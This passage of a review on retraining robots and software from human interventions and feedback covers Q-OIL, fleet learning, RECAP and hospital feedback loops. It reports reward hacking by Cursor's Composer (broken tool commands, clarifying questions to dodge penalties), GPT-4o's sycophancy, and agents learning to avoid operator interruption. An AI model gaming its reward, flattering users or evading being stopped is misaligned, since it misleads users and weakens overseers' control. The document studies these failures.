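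A simple bonus for the operator's steps would teach the robot to get stuck so that someone helps it. In reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the total future reward from each action, so a reward at one step also raises the value of the steps leading to it. In the jammed bag example, with the study's bonus of 0.025 per step and later rewards discounted by 1% per step, the operator's 20 steps would add about 0.45 to the estimated value of step 60, the robot's last bad move. That is nearly half the reward for finishing the task.

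Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics. The task critic counts only the task reward. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic's estimate for everything afterwards. The operator's steps therefore score higher, while step 60 gains nothing. The policy follows the optimistic critic and, to a small extent, copies the operator's actions. In simulations, a version with a single critic got worse as the bonus grew, while Q-OIL was stable over a fiftyfold range of bonuses.

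Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions. HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn the tasks in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. RLIF did learn the peg task from a real operator, but that was a different task and the operator was an expert.

On a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained policy that controlled two arms, and compared Q-OIL with a method that combines reinforcement learning with copying corrections.

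| Two-armed task | Method | Full task completed | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Q-OIL | 50% of 30 attempts | 18.1% |
| | Comparison | 0% of 30 attempts | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Q-OIL | 70% of 10 attempts | 10.7% |
| | Comparison | 30% of 10 attempts | 23.8% |

The backpack result is striking, but the coffee bean result is seven successes against three, a gap that chance could easily produce. Each figure also seems to come from a single training run, and another run might have given different results.

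All 200,000 steps come from eight people who already knew how to control a robot, so the evidence about people is limited. The pattern held for each of them, but they were supervising half-trained robots in a simulator, where nothing could break. An operator watching a reliable machine around real goods or people may step in at the first odd movement, or may have stopped paying close attention.

The quality of corrections also affects which method is best. When simulated operators corrected perfectly, most methods learned well and plain imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest operators. A company with highly skilled operators may therefore gain little from using Q-OIL instead of plain imitation.

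### When software does most of the intervening

All these methods need a person to watch the robot and correct it during training. UniIntervene++, the system that Lin and colleagues built on HIL-SERL, gives most of this work to software. A program called the scheduler repeatedly chooses who controls the arm for the next stretch:

- the policy that is being trained;
- a trajectory corrector, which steers the gripper back towards the path of a successful demonstration;
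- a task program, which estimates where the objects are and carries out a planned series of movements and grips.

The scheduler learns from experience how well each choice turns out. Its score for a stretch is the task reward minus penalties for using either helper and for the time taken, which favors leaving the policy in control once the policy is good enough. The helpers' recorded actions go into both of HIL-SERL's data stores, just as a person's corrections would.

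A scheduler with reliable helpers might keep choosing them and never detect that the policy had improved. UniIntervene++ therefore regularly reserves periods in which the policy must work without them. The policy passes if it gets far enough along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The periods become longer after several passes and shorter after a serious deviation or a safety problem.

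Lin and colleagues tested the system on five tasks with a real robot arm, including folding a towel and plugging in a USB connector. The trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL, or 18 more successes in 300 attempts. People controlled the arm for 0.77% of training steps, versus 54.03% with HIL-SERL.

Counting the software helpers, the robot received assistance during 56.04% of training steps, slightly more than with HIL-SERL. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, as its success rate went from zero to 88%. But much of the human expertise had moved into the task program, which somebody had to prepare in advance. When Lin and colleagues removed that program and allowed no human corrections, the policy failed every attempt on both tasks they tried.

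The person still supplies the demonstrations and can override the robot if it does something dangerous, which happened mainly early in training. On the ring task, people controlled the arm for about 24 seconds of a 131-minute run, or 0.30% of the time. But if somebody has to be ready to stop the arm throughout, they now spend more than two hours waiting for a rare emergency instead of making frequent corrections.

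Reducing human corrections also removes a source of information. A person can step in because the robot is scratching the table or crushing the bag, even if the task reward doesn't account for damage. The scheduler learns from that reward, so nothing trains it to intervene as long as the bag reaches the box.

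## Retraining a fleet from everyday operation

Most of the methods in the previous section improve one robot's policy while one person watches. When many machines run the same policy, a developer can pool their records, retrain once and send the result to every machine. But if every new example needs a skilled person at the controls, the human work grows with the fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the October 2026 study with up to 96 robots, tests whether the robots can supply the examples themselves while people only judge the results. The researchers are from Tsinghua University, the computing company Infinigence AI and AgiBot, which makes the robots.

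### From 96 robots to one policy

People still had to start the process. For each task, they recorded demonstrations, trained a first policy to copy them and improved it with HG-DAgger, taking over whenever a robot went wrong. After that, nobody showed the robots what to do. The robots repeated the task for seven to eight hours while the system ran these steps continuously:

| Step | What the system does | What people do during the run |
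|---|---|---|
| Collect | Records each robot's camera images, joint positions and movements | Reset the scene after each attempt, watch for danger, repair faults |
| Label | Sends the complete record to the cloud | Mark the attempt as a success or failure |
| Select | Stores recent successes and uses failures to choose which parts to practise | Nothing |
| Retrain | Adjusts the shared policy | Nothing |
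| Redistribute | Updates the servers that compute every robot's movements | Nothing |

The policy runs on cloud servers, so the engineers don't have to install each version on 96 robots. The servers received a new version after every 500 training steps. The researchers describe no test that a version had to pass first. Skipping such a test may be acceptable for robots that pack phones with staff nearby, but it would not be for robotaxis.

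In the 96-robot run, a fault occurred about every 22 minutes. Only the affected robots stopped, so the fleet lost just 1.3% of its working time to faults. The researchers estimate from the run's records that a system that waited for every robot before each update would have collected a third as many attempts.

Human work was probably the tighter limit. The fleet made 9,834 attempts in one working day, about 24 a minute, and each needed a label and a reset. If labeling and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, they would keep 12 people constantly busy. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 robots were moving. Since faults explain little of the idle time, most of the other 31 were probably waiting for someone to reset the scene.

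### Using failures to choose which successes to copy

Suppose a robot places the lid on a phone box at a bad angle and the lid topples over. The operator marks the attempt as a failure, which does not tell the software what went wrong or what the robot should have done. The software looks for an answer in the fleet's successful runs:

1. It takes up to three seconds of the failed run, ending a third of a second before the recording stops, because the last images may show only the aftermath.
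2. It converts the images and joint positions at each moment into a list of numbers. It then searches the stored successes for the stretch whose numbers match best, allowing for a slower pace.
3. It keeps the ten successful runs with the closest matches and adds a second before and after each matching stretch.
4. It raises the priority of the movements in those stretches, so that training selects them more often. The policy learns to copy them by ordinary imitation. It never copies movements from a run marked as a failure.

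After each search, the software updates the priority of every short sequence of movements:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the sequence inside a matching stretch

A new sequence starts with a priority of 0.5. Its priority rises to 1.44 if a matching stretch covers all of it and falls to 0.44 if nothing matches. Training then selects the fully matched sequence about three times as often as the unmatched one. If lids keep toppling, successful lid placements keep gaining priority, up to about 8.3.

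The researchers explain the benefit with a simplified task made of separate stages, all of which must succeed. In this model, the value of practising a successful example from a stage is proportional to the square of that stage's failure rate. Practising a stage that fails 10% of the time is 100 times as valuable as practising one that fails 1% of the time. Improving a weak stage does more for the whole task, and the policy also learns more from each success there. The proof assumes that the search favours the weak stages, so the method still needed a practical test.

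With 16 robots packaging phones, the full method raised the success rate from the starting policy's 79.2% to 86.7%. Training on stored successes chosen at random lowered it below the starting rate, to 64.2%. Leaving out the extra second before and after each match reduced success to 57.5%, which suggests that the robot also has to learn how to get into and out of the difficult moment.

### What the fleet learned

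The researchers tested each policy on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials on each. The last column shows how six people did when they steered the robots remotely.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after | People steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
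| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The gain on flowers is one extra success in 120 trials, which means little. The packaging result is much more impressive because the task has ten steps. If all ten were equally difficult, the failure rate per step would have fallen from about 2.3% to 0.2%. However, two failures in 120 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 94% to 99.5%. Even at the observed 98.3%, a fleet making 24 attempts a minute would fail about once every two and a half minutes.

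The people in the comparison were steering robots rather than packing boxes by hand, and their individual success rates on packaging ranged from 25% to 95%.

Only phone packaging used all 96 robots. Success on that task rose with the number of robots used in training, from 50.8% with four to 70.8% with eight, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32 and 95.0% with 64. With four or eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started, so a company with a small fleet could make its robots perform worse by training them this way. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore cannot show whether variety among robots helped or whether four robots could do as well by practising 24 times as long.

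### How one mistake reaches every robot

Pooling records lets a struggling robot benefit from a successful one. In the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most. When robot 6 failed, the software could find a success by robot 3, and every robot would receive the policy trained on that success. Companies can also share records. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reports that adding data from its partner Weave to a model's initial training cut interventions by 50%.

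One operator's habits can spread in the same way. When the researchers trained the stool-assembly policy on corrections from only one robot, its success rate on the test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. They suggest the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one person's way of working. The same kind of training with four robots reached 80.0%. Using more operators can dilute one person's quirks, but it doesn't protect against a bad habit they all share.

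Once people only label the results, they make different kinds of mistakes. If an operator marks a success as a failure, the fleet loses a good example and practises something it was already doing well. Marking a failure as a success is more serious because the fleet learns to copy the failed movements. The software's search for a better way to place the lid could then magnify the error, since runs in which the lid topples look very similar and the mislabelled one is likely to be among the closest matches.

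The system limits how long such an example stays in use. For phone packaging, each training process stores only about 100 recent successes, roughly two hours' worth. Deleting the example doesn't undo what the policy has already learned from it, though later training may. The researchers did not measure how often operators mislabelled attempts or what effect this had.

### RECAP combines corrections with the robot's own attempts

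In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe RECAP, a Physical Intelligence method that keeps using human corrections after the robot begins learning from its own attempts. They argue that corrections alone are not enough because the robot's work is disrupted when a person takes over, even experts correct unevenly, and corrections do little to make the robot faster. In RECAP, corrections mainly fix large mistakes, and the robot refines the details through its own attempts.

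After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. A separate neural network, the value function, learns from all the attempts to estimate how many steps remain until success, and gives failed attempts a very poor score. The software then judges the robot's actions by their advantage, meaning how much more progress followed than expected:

advantage = estimated steps left before − estimated steps left after − steps taken

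Suppose the estimate falls from 100 steps to 60 over 30 steps. The robot has made 40 steps' worth of progress in 30, an advantage of 10. If the estimate had fallen only to 90, the advantage would be −20. Actions with an advantage above a threshold receive the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest receive "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label, which steers the policy towards the better actions.

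RECAP can therefore learn from the movements in failed attempts, which the 96-robot method never copies. It also marks every human correction as positive, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well. That assumption may not hold, since 30% of takeovers in the Q-OIL recordings described earlier left the robot further from success.

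Training on the robots' attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso. A robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight. On box assembly, each round of training used 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions. The rate of successful assembly fell after the first round, but after the second it was twice the starting rate. These are the company's own results.

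The robots sometimes improved without corrections. With T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. In another test, the researchers wanted to stop a robot from folding a shirt with its collar facing down. Instead of demonstrating the right fold again, they counted an attempt as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

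*Learning from Fleet Experience* also compares its method, which averaged 97.3% across the five tasks, with a version of RECAP, which averaged 85.8%. On phone packaging, RECAP scored 75.0%, below the starting policy. The comparison was uneven because RECAP had one round of training and 458 new packaging attempts, while the 96-robot run produced 9,834. RECAP's early setback on box assembly suggests that a second round might have helped.

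### Cursor retrains on what programmers accept

Software companies can collect judgements much faster because users supply them as they work. Cursor makes a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The company uses these decisions for reinforcement learning, as Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

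0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and possible further edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one. At over 400 million requests a day, that is roughly 25 to 33 million requests per cycle. Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions would therefore hardly change (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model mostly became better at recognising when to show nothing, which spares programmers interruptions but gives them few additional useful edits.

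Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, an agent that makes larger changes to code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. Compared with the earlier version, the updated Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. These are also Cursor's own figures, with no margins of error.

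Frequent updates gave Composer repeated opportunities to exploit gaps in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded cases where Composer issued an invalid tool command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail to avoid a penalty. Later, it asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Engineers caught the second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

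Even a plain yes or no can be hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The system would therefore record a good suggestion as rejected if the programmer had turned away to answer the phone.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Having people judge the outcome instead of showing the right action has the same advantage as RLIF when people judge better than they act. The six people who steered the packaging robots succeeded in only 75% of their attempts, but anyone can check whether a box is closed with everything in place.

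A success-or-failure label carries far less detail than a demonstration. A typical packaging run contains about 3,500 recorded moments, each with 16 numbers to control the arms and grippers, so a demonstration supplies about 56,000 numbers, compared with a single yes or no from a label. If a robot completes seven steps perfectly but fails to push the phone into the box on the eighth, the whole run is labeled a failure and the policy copies none of it.

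Near misses also go unrecorded. The packaging test allows a robot to miss two grasps in a row if the third succeeds. If operators apply the same rule during training, a clumsy run counts as much as a clean one, and the missed grasps become examples to copy. RECAP handles this better because wasted time lowers the advantage of those movements. But its value function measures only progress, so a fast, dangerous method can score as well as a fast, safe one.

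A success label reflects damage only if somebody thought to include that damage in the criteria. In the stool test, a robot fails if it pokes the table, and in the flower test it fails if it moves the vase by more than 2 centimetres. The packaging rules require the contents to be in place and the box to be closed, but nothing in them covers scratches. A robot that scrapes the phone against the box can therefore pass, and the scraping could spread to the whole fleet. The same applies to an arm that swings quickly through the space where an operator usually reaches in to reset the scene, because the run still counts as a success if nobody's hand is there.

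Developers could ask for separate marks for damage, near misses and unsafe movements. RECAP's raters already judge several aspects of quality, which the researchers then combine into one success label. Separate marks would help only if the operator saw what happened. Someone who has to label and reset several robots may look up only after a run has ended, when no sign of a near miss remains.

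## When retraining draws the wrong lesson from its own records

Even if operators label every run correctly, the records of a working system can mislead the people who retrain it. The records show what happened while the system was in use and people were stepping in, but developers often need to know what would have happened otherwise. Three faults in the records make that hard to work out.

### Hidden outcomes, uneven checks and changed outcomes

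When an operator intervenes, nobody finds out what the machine would have done next. Suppose a safety operator brakes because a car seems slow to react to a cyclist. The car might have braked by itself half a second later, or it might have hit the cyclist, but either way the record shows a takeover and no collision. Developers who treat every takeover as a prevented crash will make the car too cautious, while those who count only collisions will conclude that it handled the cyclist well.

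Operators also check some cases more than others. For example, a package that Amazon's Robin misread with high confidence was less likely to reach a human annotator and get a corrected label. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A bank has repayment records only for applicants it lends to, and a hospital learns the final diagnosis only for patients it tests.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a simple example to show how much damage retraining on unevenly checked cases can do. The model has one adjustable number, which can range from 0 to a maximum. One type of case makes up 90% of the total and another the remaining 10%. If the developer saw the outcome of every case, training would set the number to 0. But at any setting above 0, the developer sees outcomes only for the smaller group, and those favour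 the maximum. A single retraining from any such setting therefore moves the number as far from the right answer as it can go. The model has no effect on the people it judges, so the error comes entirely from the uneven checking.

A system's own actions can also change the outcomes it later learns from. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This can happen even if the bank records every outcome and no operator intervenes.

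### A hospital alert that erases its own evidence

The opposite can also happen, when a successful system makes a danger look smaller than it is. For example, a hospital might use a model to predict a serious complication and alert staff when the predicted risk is 30% or more. One group of patients has a 50% risk without treatment. The alert leads to treatment that prevents 60% of these complications, so the record shows a complication in only 20% of the group.

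The hospital then retrains the model on this record, which doesn't show who received treatment because of an alert. The new version predicts a risk of 20%, which is below the threshold. The alerts stop, nobody gives the treatment, and harm returns to 50%.

| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Alert | Patients harmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | Yes | 200 |
| After one retraining | 20% | No | 500 |
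| After two | 50% | Yes | 200 |
| After three | 20% | No | 500 |

If each retraining uses only the latest records, the alerts keep stopping and restarting, and 300 more patients per 1,000 come to harm in each period without them. Keeping the old records only delays the problem. If the original data and each later period contain the same number of patients, the average risk in the data falls to 35%, 30% and 27.5% over the first three periods, and then the alerts stop.

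A less effective treatment, one that prevented only 30% of the harm, would have kept the alerts going, because the recorded risk would have been 35%, still above the threshold. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models behind the most successful treatments can look the least accurate, which may lead clinicians to stop trusting a model that is saving patients.

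### A simulation with 130,000 hospital admissions

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this process in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. A preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives more detail on the method.

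To test retraining, the researchers divided the records into ten periods of equal length and trained a model on one period to predict death. They simulated its use in the next period by changing the recorded outcome from death to survival for some of the patients the model had correctly flagged. These patients represented people whom staff had treated because of the prediction and saved. The share of correctly flagged patients whose outcomes were changed ranged from 5% to 75%. The researchers then retrained the model with the altered outcomes and repeated the process.

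The researchers set the threshold so that the model would catch 90% of deaths, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors who correctly receive no alert. A single retraining cut specificity by between 9% and 39%. In the test the preprint describes in most detail, specificity was 0.27 when 5% of the correctly flagged patients were saved, and 0.44 when the model had no effect on care. That is 730 false alerts per 1,000 survivors instead of 560. Retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the illustrative hospital.

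This loss is surprisingly large for so few saved patients, and part of it may have another cause. The simulation also included neglect, by recording a death for 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly rated as low risk. If 10% of patients die, the 5% rate erases four or five deaths in every 1,000 admissions, while neglect adds about four among the patients who look healthiest. Catching 90% of deaths then requires a lower threshold, which produces more false alerts. Vaid and colleagues say retraining does harm even with little or no neglect, but the most dramatic figures come from simulations that include it.

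Two further tests looked at hospitals with more than one model. In the first, staff used a model that predicted kidney injury, and the researchers later built a second model to predict death. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed it, so the records had changed before the second model was built, and its specificity was 8% to 15% lower as a result. In the other test, staff used both models at once. Acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and could make the other prediction out of date. When staff acted on 75% of correct predictions, about a quarter of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 30% of the death predictions became invalid.

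In a real hospital, nobody knows in advance how often staff will follow a model or how well their treatment will work. The low end of the simulated range is probably the most realistic. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on clinical AI, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a widely used sepsis model in 2023. If staff had acted on every alert they acknowledged and the treatment had prevented 60% of the harm, about 8% of correct alerts would have changed an outcome.

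### Evidence from hospitals that use these models

There is better evidence from live systems that clinicians' behaviour affects the records than that retraining on those records makes a model worse. The same commentary cites figures for the sepsis model sold to health systems worldwide by Epic, a supplier of hospital records software. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. This fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned to detect that a doctor was already worried. Clinicians order tests for patients they suspect have sepsis, so the order itself helps predict the diagnosis.

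*Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after hospitals began using them. The models stayed the same, so the study can show how changing conditions affect a model but not how retraining does. Balcarcel and colleagues say that evidence and guidance on updating such models are scarce. The size of the loss in the simulation is therefore still a prediction about live hospitals, though the mechanism requires only an effective treatment and a record that doesn't show what prompted it.

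### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of models that change the data they learn from. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use that model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z. Retraining on the latest records means choosing:

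next θ = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ′) over cases from D(θ)

A model is at a stable point if retraining it this way returns the same model. It is then the best fit to the records that its own use produces.

Retraining is certain to reach a single stable point if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the records can shift for a given change in the parameters. The constant γ describes how sharply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, which limits how far retraining moves them. The constant β limits how strongly a shift in the records, or in the parameters, can change the slope of the error. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, five retrainings remove about 97% or more of the distance. If it is 1 or more, retraining may still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues show that it can also go on changing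 the model forever.

The illustrative hospital has no stable point. If the model predicts 30% or more, the hospital treats and then records 20%. If it predicts less, the hospital doesn't treat and records 50%. A tiny change in the model that moves a prediction across the threshold therefore causes a large jump in the records, so no finite ε can describe the response. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the model alternates between 1 and 0.

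Suppose the staff respond gradually instead, and treat a share of the patients equal to the predicted risk. The recorded harm is then 50% minus 0.3 times the prediction. If the first prediction is 50%, retraining gives predictions of 35%, 39.5% and 38.2%, and settles at 38.5%. At that point 38.5% of the patients suffer harm, so the model is perfectly calibrated by the usual standards, but treating everyone would have reduced the harm to 20%.

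A stable model can therefore be accurate and still lead to bad care. Balcarcel and colleagues give a starker hypothetical example involving ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so these patients die, and the retrained model predicts a survival rate of 0%. Every later record matches that prediction, even if ECMO improves enough that it could save many such patients.

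Stability doesn't guarantee the lowest prediction error either. Each model's error is measured on the records that its own use creates, and a different model might create records that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the one with the lowest error must be close together when predictions have little influence on outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that with stronger influence, the only stable model can be the one with the highest error, even where retraining reliably leads to it.

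### Approval and success: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot developers often have no record of whether an answer helped. They have users' ratings, which show whether people liked it. An operator who agrees with a machine too readily leaves a similar record, full of approvals that are weak evidence of whether the machine was right.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.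 Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

An invented example shows how adding approval as an extra signal can reward flattery without anyone deciding to. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward and quality the rest, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64.

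OpenAI tested the update before release, and its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with the old one, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test could not independently check the new reward, because both relied heavily on what users liked.

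The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

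The rollback restored the old model but could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. The ratings from those days are also a bad guide for future training, since they may record approval of the behaviour that OpenAI withdrew. In its first statement, which a user posted on OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. To get better feedback, it would have to wait longer before collecting it, for instance by asking users after a week whether the advice had worked, but fewer people would answer and each update would take longer.

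### What each remedy costs

Developers can reduce all of these faults, but every remedy requires extra work or leaves some uncertainty.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost | Where it can become unethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intervention hides what would have happened | Record the machine's intended action | Changes to software and working routines | If the hospital or company lets harm happen to complete the record |
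| Operators check some cases more than others | Audit cases at random | Staff time, mostly spent on correct cases | If the check itself is risky, such as an invasive test |
| The system changes its own outcomes | Hold out some cases from its influence | Some people or machines go without help | If the help is known to prevent serious harm |
| The system changes its own outcomes | Correct for the effect of treatment | Large amounts of data and strong assumptions | If an unreliable estimate decides who goes untreated |

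**Recording the intended action.** When an operator takes over, the software can store what the machine was about to do and keep recording its proposals while the operator works, as AutoIntervene does with robot arms. Developers can then replay the scene in a simulator, although the result is only as good as the simulator. Hospitals can similarly record each prediction, whether staff acted on it and what treatment they gave. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid recommending that health systems promptly start tracking patients affected by predictions.

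The records still don't show what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. Vaid and colleagues tried adding a marker for patients whose care had changed, but models relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients. They also tried removing those patients from the training data. In the illustrative hospital, that would remove the entire high-risk group, leaving the model no data from which to learn about it. Neither method fully restored the model's performance.

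**Random audits.** Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 picks, and operators check the 100 with the lowest confidence. They find 20 errors but miss another 18 among the remaining 900. If they also check a random 5% of those 900, each error they find represents about 20 errors among the 900. But those 45 checks would find no errors about 40% of the time, so operators have to audit for many shifts, mostly checking correct picks, before they get a reliable estimate.

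Auditing a finished pick harms nobody, but in lending an audit means making some loans that the bank expects to lose money on, and in medicine it can mean giving a biopsy to someone who probably doesn't need one. Where audits are too costly or risky, Valdrighi and colleagues suggest training on something close to the worst plausible outcomes for the unchecked cases. In a simulated lending task, this did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome available. The method depends on a good estimate of the range of plausible outcomes, and its guarantee weakens as that range widens.

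**Held-out cases.** The simplest version is a fixed set of old cases that developers never use for training. *AEGIS*, a system for controlling updates to medical AI, tested each new version of a sepsis model on the same 4,067 patients and rejects any version that catches fewer than 65% of sepsis cases. The demonstration used data from a public competition, not a working hospital. In the example hospital, a set of untreated patients from before the first alert would expose the fault, because the retrained model would predict a 20% risk of harm for a group in which half were harmed. But such a set becomes less representative as patients and treatments change, and the hospital can't collect new untreated cases while the alerts are working.

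*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes how hospitals can collect records unaffected by the software's predictions before launch. They run a silent trial, in which the software makes predictions but staff don't see them. After launch, the usual method is a randomised trial, in which a control group doesn't receive the treatment. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) compares this with pausing the treatment for everyone, which could leave a whole team of staff without work. It also shows how to reweight data from treated patients to help estimate patients' risk without treatment, which could allow a smaller control group.

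A control group is easy to defend when nobody knows whether the treatment works, or when a hospital can't treat everyone and chooses patients at random. A hospital with too few staff to phone every discharged patient, for example, could call a random selection. In the illustrative hospital, holding out 100 of the 1,000 patients would cause about 30 more complications than treating them. Once doctors know that the treatment prevents that much serious harm, withholding it just to improve the training data would be unethical. So would letting a car continue towards a pedestrian to see whether it would have stopped. With a robot arm and a jammed bag, however, the operator can often safely wait and see.

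**Causal correction.** Instead of withholding treatment, developers can estimate what would have happened without it. If everyone in a group receives the treatment, the simplest correction is:

untreated risk = recorded risk ÷ (1 − share of harm prevented)

If the recorded risk is 20% and treatment prevents 60% of the harm, the correction gives the true risk without treatment, 50%. If developers think that treatment prevents only 20% of the harm, they get 25% and the alerts still stop. The correction therefore works only if developers already have a good estimate of the treatment's effect.

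Ordinary records can supply that estimate if staff treat some patients and leave similar ones untreated. But sicker patients usually receive more treatment, so a simple comparison can make a good treatment look useless. Statistical weighting can adjust for this if the records include the reasons for treatment and similar patients had some chance of going untreated. Chen and colleagues point out that patients above a fixed score have no such chance if the hospital treats all of them.

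A fixed threshold also lets researchers compare patients just above it, who receive treatment, with patients just below it, who don't. Their predicted risks are almost the same, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold shows the effect of treatment. This method needs many patients near the threshold and gives little information about the effect on those far above it. Retraining makes the comparison harder because the model and the threshold can change. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) gives the example of a patient with a predicted risk of 12%, who might receive treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. Earlier patients' outcomes can influence such changes, so the analysis has to track which model version and threshold applied to each patient.

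## Whether a machine trained on interventions learns to avoid them

In reinforcement learning, a robot that an operator stops halfway through a job misses the reward for finishing it. Training may therefore favour behaviour that makes being stopped less likely.

Some behaviour that reduces interventions is exactly what developers want. A picking arm can learn to grip bags so well that nobody needs to step in. But it could also learn to leave difficult items alone, to work where the camera has a poor view, or to make the stop harder to carry out. A reward based only on the number of interventions favours all of these. If some actions lead to fewer stops and more reward, training makes them more probable, even if the robot has no wish to escape supervision and no idea what an operator is. Plain imitation learning doesn't create this pressure directly, because it has no reward for a stop to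 reduce.

### A warehouse robot that stays out of the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then the operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which the operator did not intend.

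Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted attempts from the training data, though simple, is also likely to introduce a bias. If an operator always stopped a robot that was about to drive off a ledge, for example, the remaining records would contain only the approaches to the ledge that ended well.

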